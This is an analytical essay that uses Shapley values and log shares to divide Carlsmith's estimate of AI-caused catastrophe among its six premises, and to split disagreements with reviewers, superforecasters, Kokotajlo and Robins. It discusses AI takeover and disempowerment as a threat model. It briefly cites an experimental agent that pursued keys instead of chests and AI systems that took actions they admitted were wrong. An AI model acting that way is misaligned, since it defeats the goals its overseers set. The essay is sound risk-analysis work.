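The right-hand side is its marginal contribution in the original game when the order is reversed, so that everyone who came after it now comes before it. Every order has exactly one reverse, so averaging over all orders gives the same result for both games. Dehez, in his paper on expected payoffs, therefore calls the Shapley value "a self-dual allocation rule".

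It remains to find the dual of the shortfall. For a subset S of the premises, the shortfall game has the total v(S) = 1 − ∏ pⱼ, with the product over S. Its dual is

v*(S) = (1 − P) − (1 − product of the premises outside S) = (product of the premises outside S) − P.

On the probability scale, the value of a set of premises S is how much the product estimate would rise if the premises in S became certain and the others kept their current probabilities. Making alignment difficulty alone certain would raise the estimate from 5.1% to 12.8%, so its value is 7.7 percentage points.

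Now let A(S) be the odds against the conclusion when the premises in S have their actual probabilities and the rest are certain, so that A(S) = ∏ (1/pⱼ) − 1, again over S. Multiply this by P, the product of all the premises. The premises in S cancel, which leaves the product of the premises outside S, minus P:

P × A(S) = (product of the premises outside S) − P = v*(S).

The odds-against game is therefore the dual of the shortfall game divided by P. Dividing every total in a game by the same number divides every Shapley value by that number too, and the dual has the same Shapley values as the original, so

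φᵢ(A) = φᵢ(v*)/P = φᵢ(v)/P.

The total to divide is 1 − P for the shortfall and (1 − P)/P for the odds against. Both the values and the total have been scaled by 1/P, so each premise's share is the same:

[φᵢ(v)/P] / [(1 − P)/P] = φᵢ(v)/(1 − P).

For alignment difficulty, 0.27996/0.051376 = 5.45, which is 29.5% of 18.46. Wei and Wei derive the same relation between the two games' values in the notation of their network problem. The proof also works from any other starting point where no premise has a probability of zero, but the scaling factor is different.

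In the two-premise example, when the 50% premise moves first, it lowers the probability by 50 points and the 80% premise then lowers it by 10. Dividing these falls by the product estimate of 0.4 gives 1.25 and 0.25. The premises add the same amounts to the odds against when their order is reversed. The 80% premise raises the odds from 0 to 0.25, and the 50% premise then raises them to 1.5. Likewise, the probability falls with the 80% premise first, divided by 0.4, match the odds increases with the 50% premise first. The averages over the two orders are therefore the same on both scales, 1.125 for the 50% premise and 0.375 for the 80% premise, which give shares of 75% and 25%.

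An example in Dehez's *Cooperative product games* provides a further check. Three players multiply the total by 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, and their Shapley values are 0.303, 0.553 and 0.663 out of 1.52. These multipliers correspond to premises at 83.3%, 71.4% and 66.7%, whose product is 60.3 percentage points below 100%. Dividing that shortfall with the integral gives shares of 20.0%, 36.4% and 43.6%, the same as the players' shares of 1.52.

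The share is 29.5% on both scales because the second calculation is the first one run in reverse and divided by a constant. The two shares would match whatever probabilities Carlsmith had chosen, so their agreement is not evidence that the figure is robust. Log shares, which come from a separate calculation, are different.

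## Shares on the log-probability scale, and the scales compared

Alignment difficulty cuts Carlsmith's running product to 40% of its previous size wherever it comes in the order, although the fall in percentage points varies. The same proportional cut always lowers the logarithm by the same amount, so on the log-probability scale the premise has the same effect in all 720 orders, and that effect is its Shapley value.

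With base 2, the logarithm counts halvings. A probability of 40% is 1.32 halvings below certainty, because 2 to the power −1.32 is 0.4. The six premises together make 4.28 halvings, which take the estimate from 100% to 5.1%. Alignment difficulty therefore has a log share of 1.32/4.28, or 30.9%. In general,

log share of premise i = log pᵢ / (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ).

| Premise | Probability | Halvings | Log share | Share on the probability scale |
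|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 0.62 | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| Incentives | 80% | 0.32 | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 1.32 | 30.9% | 29.5% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 0.62 | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 1.32 | 30.9% | 29.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 0.07 | 1.7% | 2.0% |

Compared with the probability scale, the log scale gives slightly larger shares to the two premises at 40% and slightly smaller shares to the other four. A premise's value in halvings depends only on its own probability, so alignment difficulty would still contribute 1.32 halvings if the figure for timelines changed, though its share would change because the total would. If two premises are merged into one, the new premise's log share is the sum of their log shares, which is not true of shares on the probability scale.

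### Why only the logarithm removes the interaction

The order matters on the probability scale because changes in two factors interact. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, writes the change in a product bx as

Δ(bx) = bΔx + x′Δb,

where x′ is the new value of x. The first term changes x while b keeps its old value, and the second changes b after x has already moved. In the earlier example with premises at 50% and 80%, each premise's term changes by ΔbΔx when the order is reversed. This is the interaction, the 10 points that the Shapley value splits equally.

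Might some other scale remove the interaction too? Let g(P) be any continuous scale for probabilities above zero. Without interaction, lowering a premise from certainty to p must change the scale by the same amount whatever the product q of the other premises:

g(pq) − g(q) = g(p) − g(1).

Write h(P) for g(P) − g(1), the distance from certainty on this scale. The condition becomes

h(pq) = h(p) + h(q).

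Setting p and q to one half gives h(1/4) = 2h(1/2), and repeating the step shows that n halvings always have n times the effect of one. Fractions of a halving follow the same rule. The square root of one half, multiplied by itself, gives one half, so it must have half the effect. The same reasoning covers every fraction, and continuity covers the numbers in between. The distance from certainty is therefore always proportional to the number of halvings, which means that

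g(P) = g(1) + c × log P

for some constant c. Apart from the choice of zero and unit, the logarithm is the only continuous scale without interaction for all probabilities.

This makes log shares easy to calculate, but it isn't a reason to think the interaction was a mistake. If the two premises in the example are independent, the interaction is the probability that both are false, and anyone dividing the probability that the argument fails has to allocate that probability between them.

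### Starting from falsehood on the log scale

The premises' effects on the log-probability scale cannot be averaged if all six premises start at 0%, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The log of the product stays at minus infinity until the last premise moves, then jumps to a finite number. The last premise therefore has an infinite effect, and the effect of each of the first five is minus infinity minus minus infinity, which is undefined.

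Researchers often avoid taking the logarithm of zero by replacing zeros with tiny positive numbers. If every premise starts at 0.1%, alignment difficulty gets 15.6% of the rise in the log-probability and catastrophe gets 17.8%. If every premise starts at one in a billion, they get 16.3% and 17.0%. As the starting value falls, the shares approach one sixth each, the same equal split as on the probability scale.

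But that limit depends on starting every premise at the same tiny probability. If alignment difficulty starts at one in a million and the others at one in a thousand, its share is 28.4%. That share approaches two sevenths as the starting values shrink, provided the one for alignment difficulty remains the square of the value used for the others. On the probability scale, the equal split doesn't depend on such choices, because the product stays close to zero until the last premise is raised from its starting value.

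### How energy researchers and demographers split products

Other fields have been dividing products among their factors for decades. In energy research, the usual product is the Kaya identity. *Forecasting emissions through Kaya identity using Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) gives it as

emissions = population × (GDP/population) × (energy/GDP) × (emissions/energy),

where GDP is gross domestic product, the value of an economy's output. Each denominator cancels the quantity before it. The conditional probabilities in the chain rule cancel in the same way.

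Energy researchers ran into the same problem of order when dividing a change in emissions among factors. Albrecht, François and Schoors (2002), in *A Shapley decomposition of carbon emissions without residuals*, studied emissions between 1960 and 1996. The Shapley value avoids two problems with conventional methods, which gave results that depended on the order of the factors and left a large residual, a part of the change that they couldn't assign to any factor.

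The averaging is older than Shapley's paper. De Boer (2008), in *Energy decomposition analysis*, points out that Siegel used the same reasoning in 1945 for ratios instead of differences. Siegel took a geometric average over all the orders, which becomes Shapley's ordinary average on the log scale.

De Boer's example, the carbon dioxide emissions of seven Korean industrial sectors, also shows that a factor's ratio needs averaging only when it depends on the order in which the factors are changed. The size of the economy multiplies total emissions, so its growth raises them by a factor of 2.107 in every order. Emissions per unit of production differ between industries and multiply separate terms that are then added together, so their effect ranges from a factor of 0.747 to 0.758, depending on the order. Each premise in a product estimate multiplies the whole estimate, as the size of the economy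 does, so its ratio needs no averaging.

When a total has a more complicated structure, contributions to its logarithm still depend on the order. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (2020), for example, applies the Shapley value to the logarithm of economic output. The effect of each input or technology on that logarithm varies with the order, so averaging over orders is still necessary.

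The main alternative to the Shapley value in energy research is the logarithmic mean Divisia index, or LMDI, which uses log shares. *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) cites a comparison by the energy researcher B. W. Ang that found it the preferred method. The International Energy Agency uses it to estimate energy savings, according to its slides (IEA 2019). Researchers also apply it to single countries, as in *A Logarithmic Mean Divisia Index Decomposition of CO2 Emissions from Energy Use* (2024), which covers Romania from 2008 to 2022. Ang (2015), in *LMDI decomposition approach*, traces this family of methods to work on industrial electricity use in the early 1980s.

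Roux and Plank find that when researchers use LMDI to study a changing mix, such as the mix of sectors in an economy, the results are hard to understand and easy to misinterpret. A product estimate has no such mix, so this criticism doesn't directly apply.

Demographers arrived at the Shapley weights in a different way. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, divides the difference between two populations' rates among the factors that make up the rate. King and Matthews, who wrote software for the method, describe it as averaging over every combination of the other factors changing or staying the same. For six factors, Das Gupta's weights are one sixth, one thirtieth and one sixtieth, the same as in Shapley's formula.

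One of Das Gupta's examples is especially close to Carlsmith's argument because it is a chain of proportions, each taken within the group defined by the previous one. The proportion of white American women aged 15 to 19 who had a live birth outside marriage rose from 1.43% in 1971 to 4.42% in 1979. The table gives his shares of the increase beside the log shares for the same data.

| Factor | 1971 | 1979 | Das Gupta's share | Log share |
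|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single women among all women | 94.9% | 98.6% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Sexually active women among single women | 27.9% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Nonmarital pregnancies among sexually active single women | 21.4% | 29.0% | 27.2% | 27.0% |
| Live births among those pregnancies | 25.3% | 32.7% | 23.0% | 22.8% |

The starting point here is the observed rate in 1971, but demographers sometimes have a choice of starting point. Paglino (2026), in *The groupwise decomposition*, uses the same weights to divide a gap in life expectancy among groups of people, and warns that each group's contribution depends on which population is the reference.

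### Log shares in percentage points

Halvings are an unfamiliar unit, and energy researchers generally want an answer in tonnes. LMDI converts log shares into ordinary units with the logarithmic mean. For two different positive numbers a and b, this is

L(a, b) = (a − b) / (ln a − ln b),

where ln is the logarithm to base e, about 2.718. De Boer (2018), in *Energy and environmental studies*, calls it very convenient for switching between ratios and differences. Statistics Canada describes a similar use in price indexes, where it turns a geometric average of price changes into an arithmetic one.

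For Carlsmith's estimate, the two numbers are 1 and 0.051376. Their difference is 0.948624 and the difference between their natural logarithms is 2.9686, so their logarithmic mean is 0.3196. Each unit of natural logarithm corresponds to 31.96 percentage points. The natural logarithm of the probability for alignment difficulty is −0.9163, so this premise accounts for a fall of 0.9163 × 31.96 = 29.3 points.

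| Premise | Log share in points | Shapley value on the probability scale |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Incentives | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 29.3 | 28.0 |
| High-impact failures | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Disempowerment | 29.3 | 28.0 |
| Catastrophe | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Both columns add up to the shortfall of 94.9 points, apart from rounding, so an answer in percentage points need not come from splitting the probability itself. Shares on the probability scale can also be converted to halvings. Alignment difficulty's 29.5% share on that scale, applied to the total of 4.28 halvings, gives 1.26 halvings instead of 1.32.

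The converted values are less simple than the originals because they also depend on the product estimate. They also lack the proportionality that Dehez proved for the Shapley value. Raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 70% halves its Shapley value but cuts its log share in points by slightly more than half, from 29.3 to 13.5.

The two rules are more closely related than they look. Muller (2008), in *Clarifying Poverty Decomposition*, uses an integral to split a change among factors, crediting each factor with the change it causes at each moment, summed over the whole period. Researchers usually know only the values at the beginning and end, so they must assume something about the path between.

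In the integral for the Shapley value, each premise falls from certainty in a straight line, so that a 40% premise stands at 70% halfway along. Suppose instead that each premise falls at a constant percentage rate, which would put it at 63% halfway. At time t, premise i then stands at pᵢᵗ and the product at Pᵗ. The fall credited to premise i is

−ln pᵢ × ∫₀¹ Pᵗ dt = −ln pᵢ × (1 − P)/(−ln P) = −ln pᵢ × L(1, P),

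which is its log share in points. Straight lines give one split and constant percentage rates give the other.

Muller objects that the Shapley value is an arbitrary way of approximating the integral. That is a fair objection for poverty or emissions, where the factors followed an actual path that more frequent data would reveal. But Carlsmith's premises followed no such path from 100% to 40%, so no further data could show that one of these two splits is more accurate.

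### The scales side by side

The last scale in the comparison is log-odds, the logarithm of the odds for the conclusion. Log-odds run from minus infinity at a probability of 0 to plus infinity at a probability of 1, so neither end can serve as a starting point. The table gives the shares for all five scales.

| Scale | Timelines and high-impact failures, each | Incentives | Alignment difficulty and disempowerment, each | Catastrophe | Any premise, starting from falsehood |
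|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15.3% | 8.3% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 16.7% |
| Odds against | 15.3% | 8.3% | 29.5% | 2.0% | Undefined |
| Odds for | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | 16.7% |
| Log-probability | 14.5% | 7.5% | 30.9% | 1.7% | Undefined |
| Log-odds | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

Every column except the last starts from certainty. Among those columns, changing the scale moves no premise's share by more than 1.4 percentage points. Changing the starting point on the probability scale moves alignment difficulty's share from 29.5% to 16.7% and catastrophe's from 2.0% to 16.7%.

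The two scales also often agree closely in applied work. When de Boer split Dutch carbon dioxide emissions into five factors, LMDI and the Shapley value gave very similar results. But for a product estimate, the scales no longer agree closely when one premise is very improbable.

If alignment difficulty had a probability of 0.1% and the other five premises kept their values, its share would be 77% on the log scale but only 46.6% on the probability scale. At one in a million, its log share would be 87%, and it would approach 100% as the probability approached zero. Its share on the probability scale would never exceed 46.7%, the value of the integral for alignment difficulty. Even if the premise were certainly false, which by itself would make the conclusion impossible, it would account for less than half of the shortfall on that scale. The other five premises would account for the rest because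 in many orders they come first and lower the estimate before the false premise reduces it to zero.

The choice of scale therefore matters a great deal for someone who thinks one premise is almost certainly false, but hardly at all for Carlsmith's figures, which are all between 40% and 95%.

### Why the ranking never changes

In every column of shares measured from certainty, the least probable premises rank first and the most probable ranks last. This order holds on any scale that rises with the probability, and a more general version holds for other starting points.

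Let premise i start at qᵢ and end at pᵢ, with every starting probability above zero and the scale finite throughout. Take any order in which premise i moves before premise j, and pair it with the order in which the two have swapped places. Let S be the set of premises that move before both of them, and M the set that moves between them. Write v for the total of a set, as before. Over the two orders together, premise i's marginal contributions minus premise j's come to

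[v(S with i) − v(S with j)] + [v(S and M with i) − v(S and M with j)].

All the other terms cancel. Each bracket compares two situations that are identical except that in one premise i has moved and j hasn't, and in the other j has moved and i hasn't. If C is the product of the remaining premises, the two product estimates are C × pᵢqⱼ and C × qᵢpⱼ. The first is smaller exactly when

pᵢ/qᵢ < pⱼ/qⱼ.

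On an increasing scale, a smaller estimate has a smaller value, so both brackets are negative whenever premise i has the lower ratio of final to starting probability. This holds for every pair of orders and therefore for their average, so premise i has the lower Shapley value on every increasing scale.

When the estimate falls, the premise with the lowest value accounts for the largest part of the fall. If every premise starts from certainty, its starting probability is 1, so the ratio of its new probability to its starting one equals its new probability, and the least probable premise gets the largest share. A scale that falls as probability rises, such as the odds against, reverses the signs of all the values and of their total, so the order of the shares stays the same.

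When the gap between two forecasters' estimates is divided among the premises, the ratio of their probabilities on each premise determines how the premises rank. Ranking by the difference in percentage points can give a different order. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 20%, and another gives them 45% and 8%. They differ by 45 points on the first premise and only 12 on the second, but the lower probability is half the higher one on the first premise and two fifths of it on the second. The second premise therefore gets the larger share of the gap on every scale, with 56.3% for probability and 56.9% for log-probability.

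The same rule explains an odd result from the attempt to start the premises near zero probability. When all six started at 0.1%, catastrophe got a larger share than alignment difficulty because its probability had risen by a factor of 950, while that of alignment difficulty had risen by a factor of only 400.

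## Dividing the gap between two forecasters

Many people have assigned their own probabilities to the six premises in Carlsmith's report, so real disagreements can be divided among the premises. If his probabilities are the starting point and another forecaster's are the end point, the premises' Shapley values add up to the difference between the two forecasters' overall estimates.

### The reviewers and the superforecasters

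Carlsmith's employer asked outside readers to review a draft of the report and give their own probability for each premise. Twelve agreed to have their reviews published. Nine of those gave a figure for all six premises: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and an anonymous software engineer at an AI research team. The other three did not. Nate Soares, for example, gave no figure for incentives and merged the last three premises into one, so his estimate can't be compared with Carlsmith's premise by premise.

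Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters. Twenty-one superforecasters first answered nearly the same survey alone. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the superforecasters could challenge one another, and more of them joined. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a final round of updates and took the median of everyone's last forecast.

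The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower ones for the last three. Their medians multiply to 0.21%, compared with his 5.14%.

To divide that fall on the probability scale, the integral used for the shortfall needs one change. Each premise now moves in a straight line from Carlsmith's probability qᵢ to the superforecasters' pᵢ:

φᵢ = (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∏ [qⱼ + t(pⱼ − qⱼ)] dt,

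where the product again covers the premises other than i. On the log scale no integral is necessary. The superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment is one eighth of Carlsmith's 40%, or three halvings, and the whole fall is 4.62 halvings, so the log share is 3/4.62, or 65%.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Log share | Shapley value on the probability scale | Share on the probability scale |
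|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | −6.5% | +0.49 points | −9.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | −3.7% | +0.27 points | −5.6% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | −11.6% | +0.90 points | −18.3% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 29.8% | −1.80 points | 36.6% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 64.9% | −3.13 points | 63.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 27.0% | −1.66 points | 33.7% |

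On both scales, disempowerment accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap. The superforecasters were not much more optimistic than Carlsmith about accidents. Multiplying their probabilities for the first four premises gives a 10.4% chance that power-seeking systems do more than $1 trillion of damage, compared with his 13.5%. They disagreed with him mostly about whether humanity would then recover control.

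The last premise accounts for 27% or 34% of the gap, depending on the scale. Carlsmith considers it largely a question of philosophy and ethics, and gave this as an additional reason not to defer to the superforecasters. A strong record of predicting events does not obviously qualify someone to answer such a question.

### Negative shares and shares above 100%

Alignment difficulty has a negative share because the superforecasters gave it a higher probability than Carlsmith did, 58% against 40%, which raises the estimate, while their overall estimate was lower than his. Their product would have been 10.3%, twice his, if they had differed from him only on the first three premises, and 0.10% if they had differed only on the last three. The last three premises therefore account for more than the whole fall, 122% on the log scale and 134% on the probability scale, and the negative shares bring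 the total back to 100%.

A single premise can also have a share above 100%. The next table gives the largest log share for each of the nine reviewers, measured from Carlsmith's figures. The same premise has the largest share on every increasing scale, because the ratio of the two forecasters' probabilities for each premise determines the ranking.

| Reviewer | Product of the six premises | Reviewer's stated total | Premise with the largest share | Its log share |
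|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% | Alignment difficulty | 48% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% | Alignment difficulty | 39% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.5% | Timelines | 42% |
| Anonymous engineer | 2.3% | 2% | High-impact failures | 229% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% | High-impact failures | 128% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 9% | Alignment difficulty | 100% |
| Levinstein | 11.4% | 12% | Alignment difficulty | 61% |
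| Lifland | 30.0% | 30% | Disempowerment | 39% |
| Kokotajlo | 43.5% | 65% | Disempowerment | 40% |

The engineer gave high-impact failures only 10%, expecting smaller accidents and feedback to prevent them. That change alone would lower Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 0.8%, well below the engineer's own 2.3%. The engineer's higher figures for timelines, alignment difficulty and disempowerment make up much of the difference. On the log scale, a share above 100% always means that changing that premise alone would move one forecaster's estimate past the other's.

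Nanda's 100% share for alignment difficulty is easier to misread, because he also disagreed with Carlsmith on four other premises, whose effects nearly cancel. He gave incentives 50% instead of 80%, which multiplies the estimate by 0.625, and disempowerment 64% instead of 40%, which multiplies it by 1.6. These two changes cancel exactly, with log shares of −84% and +84%. His changes to high-impact failures and catastrophe almost cancel too, and he agreed with Carlsmith on timelines, so the gap between their totals is close to the effect of his 70% for alignment difficulty alone.

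Adding up the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction, gives a better idea of where two people disagree. By this measure, alignment difficulty makes up 36% of Nanda's disagreement with Carlsmith. However, the parts no longer add up to the gap between the estimates.

Dividing a gap into shares is a problem when the gap is small. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported that his own numbers for Carlsmith's premises gave 3%, though he would now say something more like 4%. He attributed the difference from Carlsmith's estimate mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies, and added that it was tiny compared with the uncertainty. As the gap between two totals shrinks, the changes from individual premises need not shrink with it, so their shares of the gap can grow without limit. If the totals are equal, the shares are undefined, even when the forecasters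 disagree about every premise. The Shapley values themselves, in halvings or percentage points, remain usable.

### Where the scale matters most

Thorstad's review is the extreme case, giving the six premises probabilities of 75%, 20%, 0.1%, 30%, 0.5% and 98%, which multiply to about one in 4.5 million.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad's review | Log share | Share on the probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
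| Timelines | 65% | 75% | −1.2% | −3.7% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% | 11.2% | 22.7% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% | 48.5% | 33.5% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 6.3% | 15.3% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 35.5% | 33.0% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | −0.3% | −0.8% |

Lowering incentives from 80% to 20% halves it twice, and the whole gap is nearly 18 halvings, so its log share is 11%. On the probability scale, changing incentives first lowers the estimate by 3.9 points, three quarters of its starting value. If alignment difficulty or disempowerment has already changed, the estimate is so low that changing incentives reduces it by very little. Incentives comes before both of them in a third of the orders, and those orders account for most of its 23% share on the probability scale.

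The log shares depend heavily on the exact value of a small probability. Had Thorstad given alignment difficulty 1% instead of 0.1%, its log share would have dropped from 48% to 37%, and disempowerment would have become the largest contributor. On the probability scale, alignment difficulty's share would have barely changed, from 33.5% to 32.8%. Few people could defend the choice between 1% and 0.1% for a claim like this, which counts against relying on the log shares here. But the probability scale has the opposite fault, because it barely distinguishes someone who thinks a premise improbable from someone who thinks it practically impossible.

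The split also separates premises that Thorstad may doubt for the same reason. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent would pursue it. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

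Thorstad considers the usual evidence for this too weak. In one experiment, an AI agent learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests, but the agent was very simple, and he expects systems trained on most of human knowledge to make fewer such mistakes. A defender could reply that a system may know what people want without being motivated to do it, but Thorstad thinks the defender still has to establish this.

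If this objection is right, it weakens alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment together. In his review those three account for 90% of the gap on the log scale and 82% on the probability scale. How the 90% divides among them depends on where he chose to enter the doubt, and someone persuaded by the same argument might have entered it elsewhere. (The review is several years older than the paper, so its numbers may not be his current ones.)

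### Kokotajlo's estimate in eight combinations

Kokotajlo, who researches AI forecasting, gave the six premises 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. The gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's can be divided by hand if the premises are put into three groups. The first group combines timelines and incentives, which concern whether anyone builds the systems. The second is alignment difficulty alone. The third combines the last three premises, which concern whether the failures become a catastrophe. Carlsmith's probabilities for the three groups are 52%, 40% and 24.7%, and Kokotajlo's are 69.3%, 75% and 83.8%.

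Three groups have eight combinations, compared with 64 for six separate premises.

| Groups at Kokotajlo's probabilities | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premises 1–2 | 6.8% |
| Premise 3 | 9.6% |
| Premises 4–6 | 17.4% |
| Premises 1–2 and 3 | 12.8% |
| Premises 1–2 and 4–6 | 23.2% |
| Premises 3 and 4–6 | 32.7% |
| All | 43.5% |

Moving premises 1–2 raises the estimate by 1.7 points if they go first, 3.2 if they go after premise 3 only, 5.8 if they go after premises 4–6 only, and 10.9 if they go last. The first and last cases each occur in a third of the orders, and the two middle cases each occur in a sixth. The average over all orders is 5.7 points, or 14.8% of the total rise of 38.4 points.

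The gap can also be divided on the other scales by converting all eight figures in the same table to logarithms or odds and then taking the same averages. Every scale has a finite total here, even those that fail when every premise starts from certainty, because nobody in this comparison gave a probability of 0% or 100%.

| Scale | Premises 1–2 | Premise 3 | Premises 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 14.8% | 30.8% | 54.4% |
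| Log-probability | 13.4% | 29.4% | 57.2% |
| Odds for | 17.3% | 32.3% | 50.4% |
| Log-odds | 13.9% | 29.8% | 56.2% |

The last three premises account for at least half of the gap on every scale. Their share is smallest on the odds scale because odds rise faster as the probability grows, so whichever group changes last gets more of the increase. Even premises 1–2 add 0.29 to the odds when they change last, but only 0.02 when they change first.

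The result fits the reasons Kokotajlo gave. He thought humanity might get no suitable warning before a disaster, doubted that it would respond well to one, and considered disempowerment very likely once high-impact failures had happened. He also expected APS systems much sooner than Carlsmith did, with a median date of 2030. But the timelines premise is only about whether they arrive by 2070, so most of that disagreement does not affect the calculation.

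### Totals that the premises do not explain

Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, while the product of his premise probabilities was 43.5%. He thought the product was too low because of the "multiple-stage fallacy", the tendency for long lists of premises to push an estimate down, which Carlsmith also worried about. The 21.5-point difference can't be attributed to any of the premises.

One option is to add a fourth contributor, a factor of 1.49 that raises Kokotajlo's product to his stated total. This factor accounts for 16% of the gap between 5.1% and 65% on the log scale and 17% on the probability scale. If the factor is always applied last, as a correction, its share on the probability scale rises to 36%. Applying it last is closer to what Kokotajlo did, since he adjusted a finished product, but it gives up the Shapley value's averaging over orders.

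The superforecasters' overall median was 1%, nearly five times the product of their six medians. Their premise probabilities lower Carlsmith's estimate by 4.6 halvings, and this unexplained factor of nearly five then raises it by 2.3 doublings. On the log scale, the gap between the two overall estimates is therefore almost half smaller than the premises alone would produce.

This can happen even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters assign two premises probabilities of 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%. Multiplying each forecaster's two probabilities gives 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and the product of those medians is 4%. The six superforecaster medians may likewise describe a set of beliefs that no individual superforecaster held, which is a reason to be careful with any split that uses them.

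The superforecasters' answers to other questions add to the doubt. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, but their median for APS systems by the same date was 80%. The two are defined differently, so the answers don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions could explain so large a difference. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. That forecast covers a longer period than Carlsmith's question, so it doesn't show whether 1% or 0.2% better summarizes their view.

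### Robins's eleven claims

The same method can divide a change in one person's view. Liam Robins, a mathematics student when he made his first estimate, took his eleven claims against doom from the podcast host Liron Shapira. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) assigned them probabilities and got a 30.63% probability of doom before further adjustments. He soon lowered his probability that AI would not try to conquer the universe from 50% to 25%, which raised the figure to about 37.5%. In the 2026 revision, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the figure is 42.22%.

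In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a recorded debate with Robins, Shapira cautioned that his claims were not precise enough to multiply as if they were independent events. The chain rule does not require independence, but it does require conditional probabilities, and Robins states the conditions for only some claims.

His estimate is not a plain product, either. If everything that could prevent doom had to fail, his 2026 figures would give only 6.6%. The published totals instead fit a tree with two ways to reach doom. In one, a misaligned AI takes over, which has a probability of 32.9%. In the other, AI turns out to be moral, unambitious or successfully aligned, but the peace that should follow fails, which adds 9.3%. (One of the two claims about AI's limits, each at 1%, also seems to lead to this second branch, but it makes almost no difference.)

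The Shapley value works for a tree because it requires only a total for each combination of old and new probabilities. Three figures changed between the 37.5% and 42.2% estimates. Robins merged two of Shapira's claims into the last claim in the table.

| Claim | Before | 2026 | Shapley value | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is not coming soon | 15% | 5% | +4.45 points | 95% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% | +4.30 points | 92% |
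| People would identify and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30% | −4.07 points | −87% |

The net rise of 4.7 points is the sum of larger changes in opposite directions. Recent progress made Robins more confident that AGI would arrive by 2040, and AI systems that took actions they admitted were wrong made him doubt that intelligence brings morality. Over the same year, companies and governments responded to several well-publicised incidents, and he became more hopeful that people would catch a dangerous system in time. This lowered his estimate by nearly as much as either of the other changes raised it.

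### Adjustments after the multiplication

Little of this appears in the headline figures, because Robins adjusted his results afterwards. In 2025 he multiplied 30.63% by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters expected humanity to be fine, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. The result was 2.76%.

These factors should have their own shares. On the log scale, the superforecaster factor accounts for 45% of the fall from certainty to 2.76%, more than the 33% for all of Shapira's claims combined. The factor for developers and officials accounts for 14%, and the one for the historical record accounts for 8%. A commenter on the post noted that the three factors multiply to 0.09, so the final answer could not have exceeded 9% even if the claims had made doom certain.

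The superforecaster factor also had a weak basis. Robins relied on an average of 0.12% from a Forecasting Research Institute study, run in April and May 2023, of what drives disagreement about AI risk. As another commenter pointed out, that figure came from a group recruited for its scepticism about AI risk, so it did not represent superforecasters in general.

Robins called the adjustments "Bayes factors", but a Bayes factor multiplies odds, and he multiplied probabilities. Multiplying the odds by the same three numbers lowers 30.63% to 3.8% instead of 2.76%. Each adjustment would then change the log-odds, instead of the log-probability, by a fixed amount.

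In 2026 he dropped two of the factors and replaced the third with a weighted average in which superforecasters get 60% of the weight. Their median forecast is for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is somewhat different from what he was estimating. His headline estimate rose from 3.38%, after the 2025 correction, to 17.42%.

This rise came from new probabilities for the claims and a new method of adjustment. With the old method, the new probabilities would have raised the headline figure by 0.4 points. With the new method, they raise it by 1.9. The average of the two is 1.1 points of the 14.0-point rise, so the new probabilities account for 8% of the rise and the new method for 92%. On the log scale, the probabilities account for 7%. Comparing only Robins's probabilities for the claims would therefore miss nearly all of the rise. Robins himself wrote that most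 of the increase came from changing his model.

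## What it means to treat a conditional premise as certain

Measuring from certainty means setting premises to 100%, which is ambiguous when their probabilities are conditional. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is the probability that AI systems take power from almost everyone, given that they have already caused more than $1 trillion of damage. If someone is certain that damage on that scale would lead to disempowerment, but doesn't know whether the damage will happen, the estimate rises from 5.1% to 12.8%. If they are certain that disempowerment will happen, they must also be certain that the damage will happen, and the estimate rises to 95%.

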